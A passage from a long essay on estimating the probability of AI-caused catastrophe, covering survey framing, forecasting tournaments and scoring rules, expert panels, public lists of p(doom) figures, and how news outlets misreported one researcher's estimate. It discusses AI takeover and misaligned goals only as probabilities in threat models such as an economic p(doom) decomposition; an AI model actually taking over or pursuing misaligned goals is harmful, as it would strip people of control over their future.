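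People often leave out unlikely disasters when asked what worries them. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at 5% may still talk about rent and their parents' health, because they deal with those problems every week. Failing to mention a risk is evidence that it doesn't occupy someone's thoughts, but much weaker evidence that they consider it negligible.

The open question misses concerns that people hold but don't volunteer, while the closed one may create opinions they didn't have before reading it. Researchers could measure the gap by asking the same people both questions, with the open one first so that the word "extinction" doesn't suggest an answer. They could then ask people who gave 5% or more but hadn't mentioned extinction why they left it out.

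## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

ESPAI's organisers paid researchers $50 for answering, regardless of the quality of their answers. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets pay people for being right, which gives them a reason to think carefully and say what they believe. This works for elections and inflation, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward.

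### Why accuracy can't be rewarded

Many tournaments use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an election upset has a 20% chance and forecasts 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Forecasting 0% or 40% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.20.

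If the event is extinction, the first half of that sum drops out, because nobody will be alive to be penalized for a forecast that was too low. That leaves 0.8 × *f*², where *f* is the forecast, which is smallest when *f* is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about their score would say 0% whether they believed the probability was 0.1% or 90%.

Prediction markets have the same flaw. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price of a share normally indicates how likely traders think the event is. But the value of a share also depends on what a dollar will buy after the event. If *p* is the buyer's probability and *m* is the worth of a dollar after the event relative to its worth otherwise, the most they should pay, ignoring interest, is

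*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

| Buyer's probability | Ordinary event (*m* = 1) | Disaster that leaves money worth a tenth as much (*m* = 0.1) | Extinction (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 0 |
| 20% | 20 cents | 2.4 cents | 0 |
| 90% | 90 cents | 47 cents | 0 |

A prediction market share that pays out if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is nearly sure extinction will happen, because no one would be left to collect. Markets would also understate the risk of a disaster that left survivors with little to spend their winnings on.

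In practice the price might not fall to zero. Suppose shares in extinction by 2100 sell for 20 cents. A trader could pay 80 cents for the opposite share, which pays $1 if humanity survives, and profit in every future where they could spend the money. But a gain of 20 cents over 74 years is a return of only 0.3% a year, so few traders would bother to correct the price. A high price would therefore be no better evidence of the risk than a low one.

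### Bets, proxies and other people's answers

A person who bets that AI will end the world can't use winnings paid afterward, so one solution is to pay that person first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet looks as though it implies a probability of 50%, but Caplan could have invested the $100 for those 13 years instead. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation, the bet is fair when the probability of doom is

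1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

The break-even probability is 50% with no return, 35% if *r* is 2%, 17% if *r* is 4%, and about zero if *r* is 5.5%. Someone with no fear of AI might accept Yudkowsky's side of the bet if their bank charged 8% above inflation for a loan. The bet also covers only the years to 2030, and $100 is too little to reveal much about anyone's beliefs. Raising the stakes would be difficult, because a lender would want security for a large loan, and a borrower who has to set aside enough to repay it can't spend the money before the world ends.

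Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, so the organisers can pay out as soon as everyone has answered. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 3% will earn the most by predicting 3%. The method's designers hope that when the two groups can't communicate, each will find that the best way to predict the other's answer is to work out the truth.

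*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that reciprocal scoring works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. It has performed as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where there was evidence to study. There is much less evidence about extinction, and once somebody has published a median, forecasters in the next tournament can repeat it.

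Organisers can also score people on questions that resolve within a few years, then give more weight to the long-range estimates of those who did well. But a good record on everyday questions is almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. The same essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one who reports it exactly and one who never gives an estimate below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would have to compare them on about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

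The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. According to the essay, this gives uncertain forecasters a reason to choose the high end of their range, but that isn't necessarily a bias. If someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, their overall probability is the average, about 0.5%, which is also the forecast with the best expected score.

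### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognised in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the institute published the results in 2023.

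The tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a few years. To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, companies and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on existential risk in general.

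Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate groups, before each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for another round of debate and forecasts. Participants could win money for accuracy, including on predictions of one another's answers, and for persuading others. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

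The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%, about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. These figures exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so estimates of existential catastrophe would presumably have been higher.

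The medians make each group look more united than it was. A quarter of the AI specialists gave estimates of 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Some participants later blamed the format for the failure to agree. The two sides had already been working for months when they met, and nobody had to keep posting in the forum. One participant suspected that people had grown loyal to their original teams. Another had never seen a long exchange of written comments change anyone's mind and had wanted to set up calls instead. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so many arguments may have gone unanswered because the person who could have answered them had left.

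### How each side was selected

Some of the experts came from networks of people who already worried about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The expert percentages are for all 80 experts, so they may not describe the AI specialists well.

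Joining the tournament was also more unusual for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already made forecasts as a hobby or a job. A reader of the results suggested that the experts who signed up might be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including AI doom. The organisers could look for signs of this by comparing the first forecasts of experts who dropped out with those of experts who stayed.

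However, this recruitment did not obviously inflate the specialists' median. At 3%, it was lower than the 5% from ESPAI's much broader sample of researchers. ESPAI's question covered more than extinction by 2100, which may have raised its figure, but we would still expect a group full of worried people to give a higher median than 3%.

Superforecasters were selected differently. They earned the title on questions that resolved quickly, mostly about politics and economics, where the safest guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen. Suppose one forecaster gives every dramatic change a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. Over 100 questions in a field where such changes happen 3% of the time, their total Brier penalties would be about 2.9 and 3.4, so the cautious forecaster would win. In a field where dramatic changes happen 20% of the time, the penalties would be about 19.2 and 17.0,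 so a tournament in the first field would have selected the worse forecaster for the second.

That would make superforecasters too sceptical about AI. The essay on unreliable probabilities suggests that forecasters may instead be too worried, because forecasting overlaps with effective altruism and people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take it up. This could be true of online forecasting communities, but it explains the 2022 results poorly, since only 9% of these superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup and their median estimate was well below 1%.

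### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

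| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent. Faster general progress would have raised all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests.

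The gap has not closed since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The experts may simply expect technology to move fast, whether or not it does. They also expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters were closer, at $4.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and cautious forecasts score well on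 such questions.

The institute also found that participants' accuracy scores had correlations close to zero with all their estimates of risk by 2100. If the more accurate forecasters had been more worried than the others, or less worried, we would have some reason to move towards their estimates, but the results on these 38 questions give us none. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

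The AI questions therefore don't show that 3% was right and 0.38% was wrong. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is advancing quickly has a reason to raise their estimate, but they might also have doubted that powerful AI would kill everybody, and no test score is direct evidence about that.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, closer to the experts' estimates than to the superforecasters'.

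In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median for AI-caused extinction was 1 in 30 million, which is lower than 2% (1 in 50) by a factor of 600,000.

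Such a large framing effect suggests that many people had no definite probability in mind. On a scale from 0 to 100, 2 feels like a small number. People who have just read about lightning and newborn presidents may place a remote danger near the end of that list. The researchers changed both the examples and the format, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They could test this by giving one group percentages with rare examples and another "1 in X" with common ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

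Katja Grace, whose own survey asks for percentages, gives several reasons on the AI Impacts blog for doubting that the result undermines her median of 5%. It is, to her knowledge, a single surprising finding, and nobody has shown that it applies to people with more mathematical training. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny fraction. If thinking about rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have given lower estimates than others, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

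These are good arguments against the idea that 5% is a minuscule estimate rounded up. They are weaker if the respondent had no number in mind until the question supplied a scale. Grace also notes that, even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable. An average person who says 1 in 30 million is claiming great confidence about the rest of the century, perhaps without meaning to.

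One of the institute's staff expected superforecasters and experts to be less affected than the public, because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but a far smaller effect could still matter. If the new format lowered the AI specialists' estimates by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their median would fall from 3% to 0.005%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

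### Sceptics and worried experts

The institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the results, published in 2024, 22 participants discussed the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median of 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so this gap does not estimate how much experts and superforecasters differ in general.

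The collaboration helps rule out one easy explanation for the disagreement in the tournament, that people had not listened to each other. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. According to the essay on unreliable probabilities, many of the disagreements came from worldviews that went beyond AI, which a few more hours of discussion about AI would be unlikely to change.

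Participants also looked for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. A person's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates after each possible outcome, weighted by probability. If a sceptic at 0.12% thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, learning that it happened can therefore at most double their estimate, to 0.24%. An event could raise their estimate to 5% only if they had given it a chance of no more than 2.4%. Both the sceptics and the worried group could therefore expect to keep their broad views after most plausible news.

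Some of the gap may also come from how catastrophe was defined. One reader objected that the collaboration counted a catastrophe only if it caused extinction or a collapse of the economy or the population. A takeover by AI systems that ran a booming economy and kept many people alive would not have qualified, even though humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

### A standing panel

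In June 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a fixed group of forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, covers 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The organisers chose whom to approach, so the panel's membership depends on whom they consider an expert. The four professions gave similar forecasts of AI progress in the early rounds, so the choice of experts may not matter much for those forecasts, but the professions could still differ about risk.

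The first report wrongly stated that the expert panellists saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outperforming any human software engineer and compressing years of research into days or weeks. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it should answer 23%, even though they see no chance of a majority choosing it, and so should someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and otherwise expects nobody to.

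Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording. The underlying problem resembles that of reciprocal scoring. Asking what other people will say makes a vague question possible to score, but the answer is then a prediction about those people. The question about artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) at least produces a probability, which is the chance that more than half the panel will agree it has arrived.

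LEAP surveyed experts about catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their forecasts of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts made forecasts assuming slow progress, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without either assumption, along with forecasts that the institute collected from four leading AI models in September.

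| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures are not estimates of p(doom), because they include disasters that most of humanity could survive and recover from, and they exclude a bloodless takeover by AI. Still, estimates of the risk depend heavily on expectations about progress. The experts' figure for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the specialists did, which could explain part of the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction.

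The two groups were much closer on smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters are evidently willing to predict serious harm from AI.

Human incentives may still affect the AI models' forecasts, even though the models have no financial stake or professional standing to protect. Companies with an interest in the answer trained them, on text that probably includes many published estimates. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. For extinction, researchers would have too few outcomes to score the AI forecasts,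 as they do with human ones.

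## Lists of named people's estimates

Surveys and tournaments combine the answers of mostly anonymous participants. Lists of named people's estimates are more entertaining, and researchers often draw on them, but the people on them aren't a random sample.

To get onto a list, a person usually has to be well known, be asked about the risk, answer with a number and be noticed by a compiler. Small advantages at each step multiply. If a high estimate doubled someone's chances at each of the last three steps, that person would be eight times as likely to be listed.

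The question also excludes people who reject its premise that human extinction would be bad. An August 2025 copy of Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* lists the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton at 0%, noting that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. Someone with that view could expect humanity to die out and still answer 0%. Editors had removed him by March 2026, which was reasonable, but this also removed readers' only sign that a leading researcher rejected the premise.

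Compilers sometimes supply the number themselves. A June 2025 copy of *P(doom)* lists Sam Altman's estimate as above 50% because of an old remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The current entry lists it only as above zero. Michael Aird started a database of existential risk estimates in 2020. When a reader sent him a gloomy quotation from a book, he entered the quotation but left the estimate blank.

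### Wikipedia's table

On 5 December 2026, Wikipedia's p(doom) table listed 39 people. Altman and Demis Hassabis had said only "above zero". The other 37 estimates have a median of 20% and a mean of 36%, using the midpoint of each range and the stated limit of entries such as ">80%". The median is four times the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Of the 37, 18 come out at 25% or more, compared with about one in ten of the researchers who gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome. The occupations show that the list isn't a sample of those researchers. If it were, people at 25% or more would have to be about 8.5 times as likely as the rest to appear on it.

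| Group | People | Gave a figure | Group's median | Median of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers and campaigners | 14 | 14 | 77.5% | 10% |
| Current and former AI company founders and heads | 9 | 7 | 17.5% | 24% |
| Journalists, entertainers, investors and a cryptocurrency founder | 8 | 8 | 9% | 27.5% |
| Other computer scientists and engineers | 5 | 5 | 15% | 27.5% |
| Two philosophers and a former regulator | 3 | 3 | 10% | 27.5% |

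Without the safety researchers and campaigners, the median falls from 20% to 10%. Some of them could be classified differently, but counting David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Max Tegmark as ordinary academics brings the median up only to 13.5%. Removing the journalists, entertainers and investors instead raises the median from 20% to 27.5%, because most of them gave low figures. Removing both groups leaves 15 people, with a median of 15%.

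The safety specialists may be right, and their knowledge of the subject is a good reason to include them. But the table's median depends mostly on how many of them the editors include compared with everyone else.

The repeated 27.5% is also only the midpoint of 5–50%, a range that three people gave. Nobody in the table gave a single figure between 20% and 50%. Using the low end of every range would lower the overall median to 10%, and using the high end would raise it to 25%. Replacing Geoffrey Hinton's all-things-considered 10–20% with his independent impression of over 50% would by itself raise the median to 27.5%.

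The median, calculated the same way, was 32.5% in August 2025 and 27.5% in *P(doom)*, a copy from March 2026 (leaving out one joke entry with a negative probability). Nobody listed in both the August 2025 and December 2026 versions had a newer, lower estimate, so the drop in the median doesn't show that prominent people had become less worried. Vitalik Buterin's estimate rose from 10% to 12%, and Zvi Mowshowitz's from 60% to 70%.

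The median fell because editors corrected an error and changed who was on the list. They had listed Yoshua Bengio at 50%, which was his probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. In the same 2023 interview, he put the probability of a catastrophe at about 20%. After August 2025, editors also added eight people who gave figures, and five of those figures count as 10% or less in this calculation.

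### One column, many questions

The percentages in Wikipedia's table appear in one column, but they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Evan Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty covers 100. Geoffrey Irving's estimate assumes a world with superintelligence. The software engineer known as 15 gives less than 1% for extinction by 2100, after allowing for people stepping in to prevent it.

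The table lists Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the funder Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%, but this is the range of opinions he found reasonable, not his own estimate. In the cited passage, he imagines that very powerful AI arrives soon and says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%. The midpoint method turns this range into an estimate of 50%.

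The dates are unreliable too. Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% is from 2011 but is dated May 2025, when an editor looked up the interview. The estimates from Dan Hendrycks and the software engineer Grady Booch are dated 7 December 2023, but the source cited for both in the August 2025 copy is a magazine article from 12 July 2023. Somebody probably read 12/07 as 7 December. Sorting the table by date would therefore give a misleading history of opinion.

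The notes explain many of these differences, and most of the entries have sources that readers can check.

### Other lists and their rules

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The list includes 22 people, 18 of whom are also in Wikipedia's table, so the two lists are hardly independent. It also includes four groups of survey or tournament participants and gives each group one line, the same space it gives an individual blogger.

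PauseAI intersperses its list of people's estimates with other dangers for comparison, including a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumps and the yearly risk of a shark attack. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has a 17% chance of killing the player, and ten pulls, with a fresh spin before each, have an 84% chance. These comparisons make the percentages easier to imagine, but they mix the risk to one person on one occasion with the risk to humanity over an unstated period.

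PauseAI ends the page by inviting readers to join whatever their p(doom) is. As a campaign, it has an obvious reason to show alarming numbers, but it also lists the low estimates from Yann LeCun and the superforecasters, and warns that people use different definitions. For machine-learning researchers, it shows a mean and gives the lower medians in a note.

Aird tried to collect every estimate he could find. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, he explains that people kept relying on the informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference, which had only 13 participants, according to a later review. He hoped a wide range of estimates would stop readers from anchoring on one source. But he warned that people who make such estimates tend to be especially concerned about existential risk, so even a complete collection would probably lean towards pessimism.

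The May 2020 copy of Aird's database has nine entries for AI, from 0.05% to 50%. Their median, again using midpoints, is 5%, a quarter of the median in Wikipedia's table. Prominent people may have become more worried since 2020, but Aird also found reports and surveys that a list of well-known people would leave out.

James Fodor gave the lowest figure in response to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%. He said he did so largely to show how much he disagreed. Many sceptics never have such an occasion to produce a number, so even a thorough search for estimates will miss their views.

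Aird's database has separate columns for what each person was estimating and whether Aird had properly read the source, along with notes about doubtful cases. He also warns that the estimators had often seen one another's figures. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia. The same number may therefore appear on three lists only because two compilers consulted the first.

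### Marking conflicts of interest

The Simon Fraser University chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, sorts people into four groups by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, from those who think such controls are enough to those who think alignment is unsolvable. This could separate two people who both say 50% for different reasons. However, someone who expects AI progress to stall has no natural place in the chart, because every group is defined by a view about control.

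The chart marks conflicts of interest with a dot, which it defines in two ways. The legend applies it to anyone who builds or funds the systems in question, while the note underneath limits it to people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI. An investor like Marc Andreessen or a staff researcher like Hubinger would get a dot under the first definition but not the second.

Under either definition, the chart marks only one kind of interest. Campaigners and the staff of safety nonprofits can also have money or reputation at stake, but the chart does not mark them with a dot. The chart accompanies *Treacherous Tech*, a book due in 2027 in which Leiss and Smith call for an indefinite global pause on frontier AI under the slogan "Stop AI!".

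Marking some people in a list as compromised is useful if it prompts readers to ask what those people could gain or lose, but it doesn't show which way to adjust their estimates. In Wikipedia's table, seven company founders and heads have numerical estimates. These range from below 0.01% to 50%, and their median is close to that of the whole table. Listing everyone's employer and main source of income would be fairer, and would let readers make their own comparisons.

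### Lists in research

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's table as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Wikipedia defines the risk more broadly, and at the time the table included a technology journalist and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more careful and warns that time spans and definitions vary. It says individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty, citing Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources. But the five people it lists as examples all gave estimates of 46% or higher, so the examples cover only roughly the upper half of that range.

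Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use PauseAI's figures to illustrate an economic model. In their model, *p*₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over, and *p*₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start. If its goals are good at first, *p*₄ is the probability that it can't correct them when circumstances change. The total is

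p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

They then choose four values that roughly reproduce each person's published estimate. For Bengio's 20%, they set all four to 50%, which gives 19%. For Dario Amodei's 10–25%, they assume the AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that it can't correct itself, which gives 20%. Either set of values would fit either man's estimate, because many combinations of four values give about the same result.

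Growiec and Prettner say that the four values are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. But they still assume that every estimate refers to a catastrophe following an AI takeover. PauseAI warns that some people also count disasters such as an AI-designed biological weapon. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction by 2100, while the model also counts permanent disempowerment.

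These problems don't undermine the paper's main argument, which doesn't require any of the estimates to be correct. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth and how much it should pay to remove that risk, but they decline to predict the risk itself. A paper that averaged PauseAI's figures to set a safety budget would be much more vulnerable to these problems.

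Beard, Rowe and Fox found in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that existential risk researchers often repeated estimates from badly applied methods even when sounder ones existed. CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts their database, advises people in *Databases of existential risk estimates* not to repeat the database's figures blindly as facts or combine them without checking what each one measures.

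### What lists are good for

A list can disprove a claim about all AI scientists, however its compiler chose the names. The entries for Hinton and LeCun are enough to show that some distinguished AI scientists take the danger seriously and some don't, but they don't show how common either view is.

Lists can also show how much informed people disagree, if they answered the same question. AI Impacts' list covers only people working in AI safety, but it specifies the event and the year. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, using the same breakdown of the problem, estimated 77%, a gap that different definitions or dates can't easily explain.

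The same list shows Carlsmith raising his estimate to over 10% a year later, again for the same event. In 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Wikipedia's table now lists his estimate as 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom, for any scenario in which people doom themselves and AI helps to cause it. He may have become more worried, but the broader question could account for much of the rise.

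Several entries for one person can be more informative than one. In 2019 Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI would cause a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a typical amount and 10–20% with the best. A single number would not show how much difference he thought the work could make.

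## News coverage and the figures it repeats

Far more people read news stories about AI risk than read surveys or lists of estimates. A story has room for only a few figures, and a reporter has to pick them quickly. One estimate from September 2026 is easy to trace from the original post to the headlines because it spread publicly within about a day.

### From a post to a headline

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* before he announced his resignation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says Coxon had arranged the story as an exclusive. In the story, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished, Coxon said that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he gave no probability.

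Coxon posted his announcement on X shortly after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in the posts' ID numbers, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from existing models low, but was worried about AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

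Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three the next day. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported Coxon's resignation about 20 hours after Hubinger's reply but did not mention Hubinger or his estimate.

Many other outlets put the number in the headline. Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also gave the ten-year period, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) did not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted "I personally think" in full. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) was one of the few to report that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all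 humans'* began by reporting that he had reassured the public that Anthropic was "trying its best", although in his post he went straight on from those words to admit that Anthropic had no plan.

The worst headline was probably Chen's (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which names the wrong person, gives the wrong period and leaves out "more than". The article's summary attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the right period. "By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" are easy to confuse, but if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before 2030 would be only about 3%. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's estimate covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

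People who thought the estimate was nonsense also misreported it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) attributes the figure to Coxon and says Hubinger agreed with it. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) says Hubinger was talking about "his company's technology", but he had said only "AI".

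Some writers made Hubinger sound more important or more official than he was. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, but Fortune (2026) called him the company's "current head of alignment". The computer scientist Newport described him and Marks as "representatives" of an American company in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. But Hubinger had called the estimate personal, and Marks had said he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

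### The figures printed beside it

Axios chose Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to put Hubinger's number in context. All three had previously given estimates of 10% or more. It also quoted Paul Christiano, who expected humanity to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, and said most people could then die.

In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) also cited Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is alarming, but it isn't a forecast of extinction. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and the probability of a takeover in which most people die at half that.

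Axios's explainer on p(doom) included a chart of estimates by the 272 specialists who had compared different kinds of AI risk. The highest was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The chart also showed a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information, so the specialists were clearly not estimating extinction. A reader could easily have thought they were, since the article was about how AI could kill everyone.

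Nolan correctly reported medians from the 2022 round of ESPAI of 5% for AI causing extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10% for people losing control of AI with the same result. But she called the 10% figure close to Hubinger's, although the survey question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher could answer 10% and still put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at 1%.

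### A personal guess and a job title

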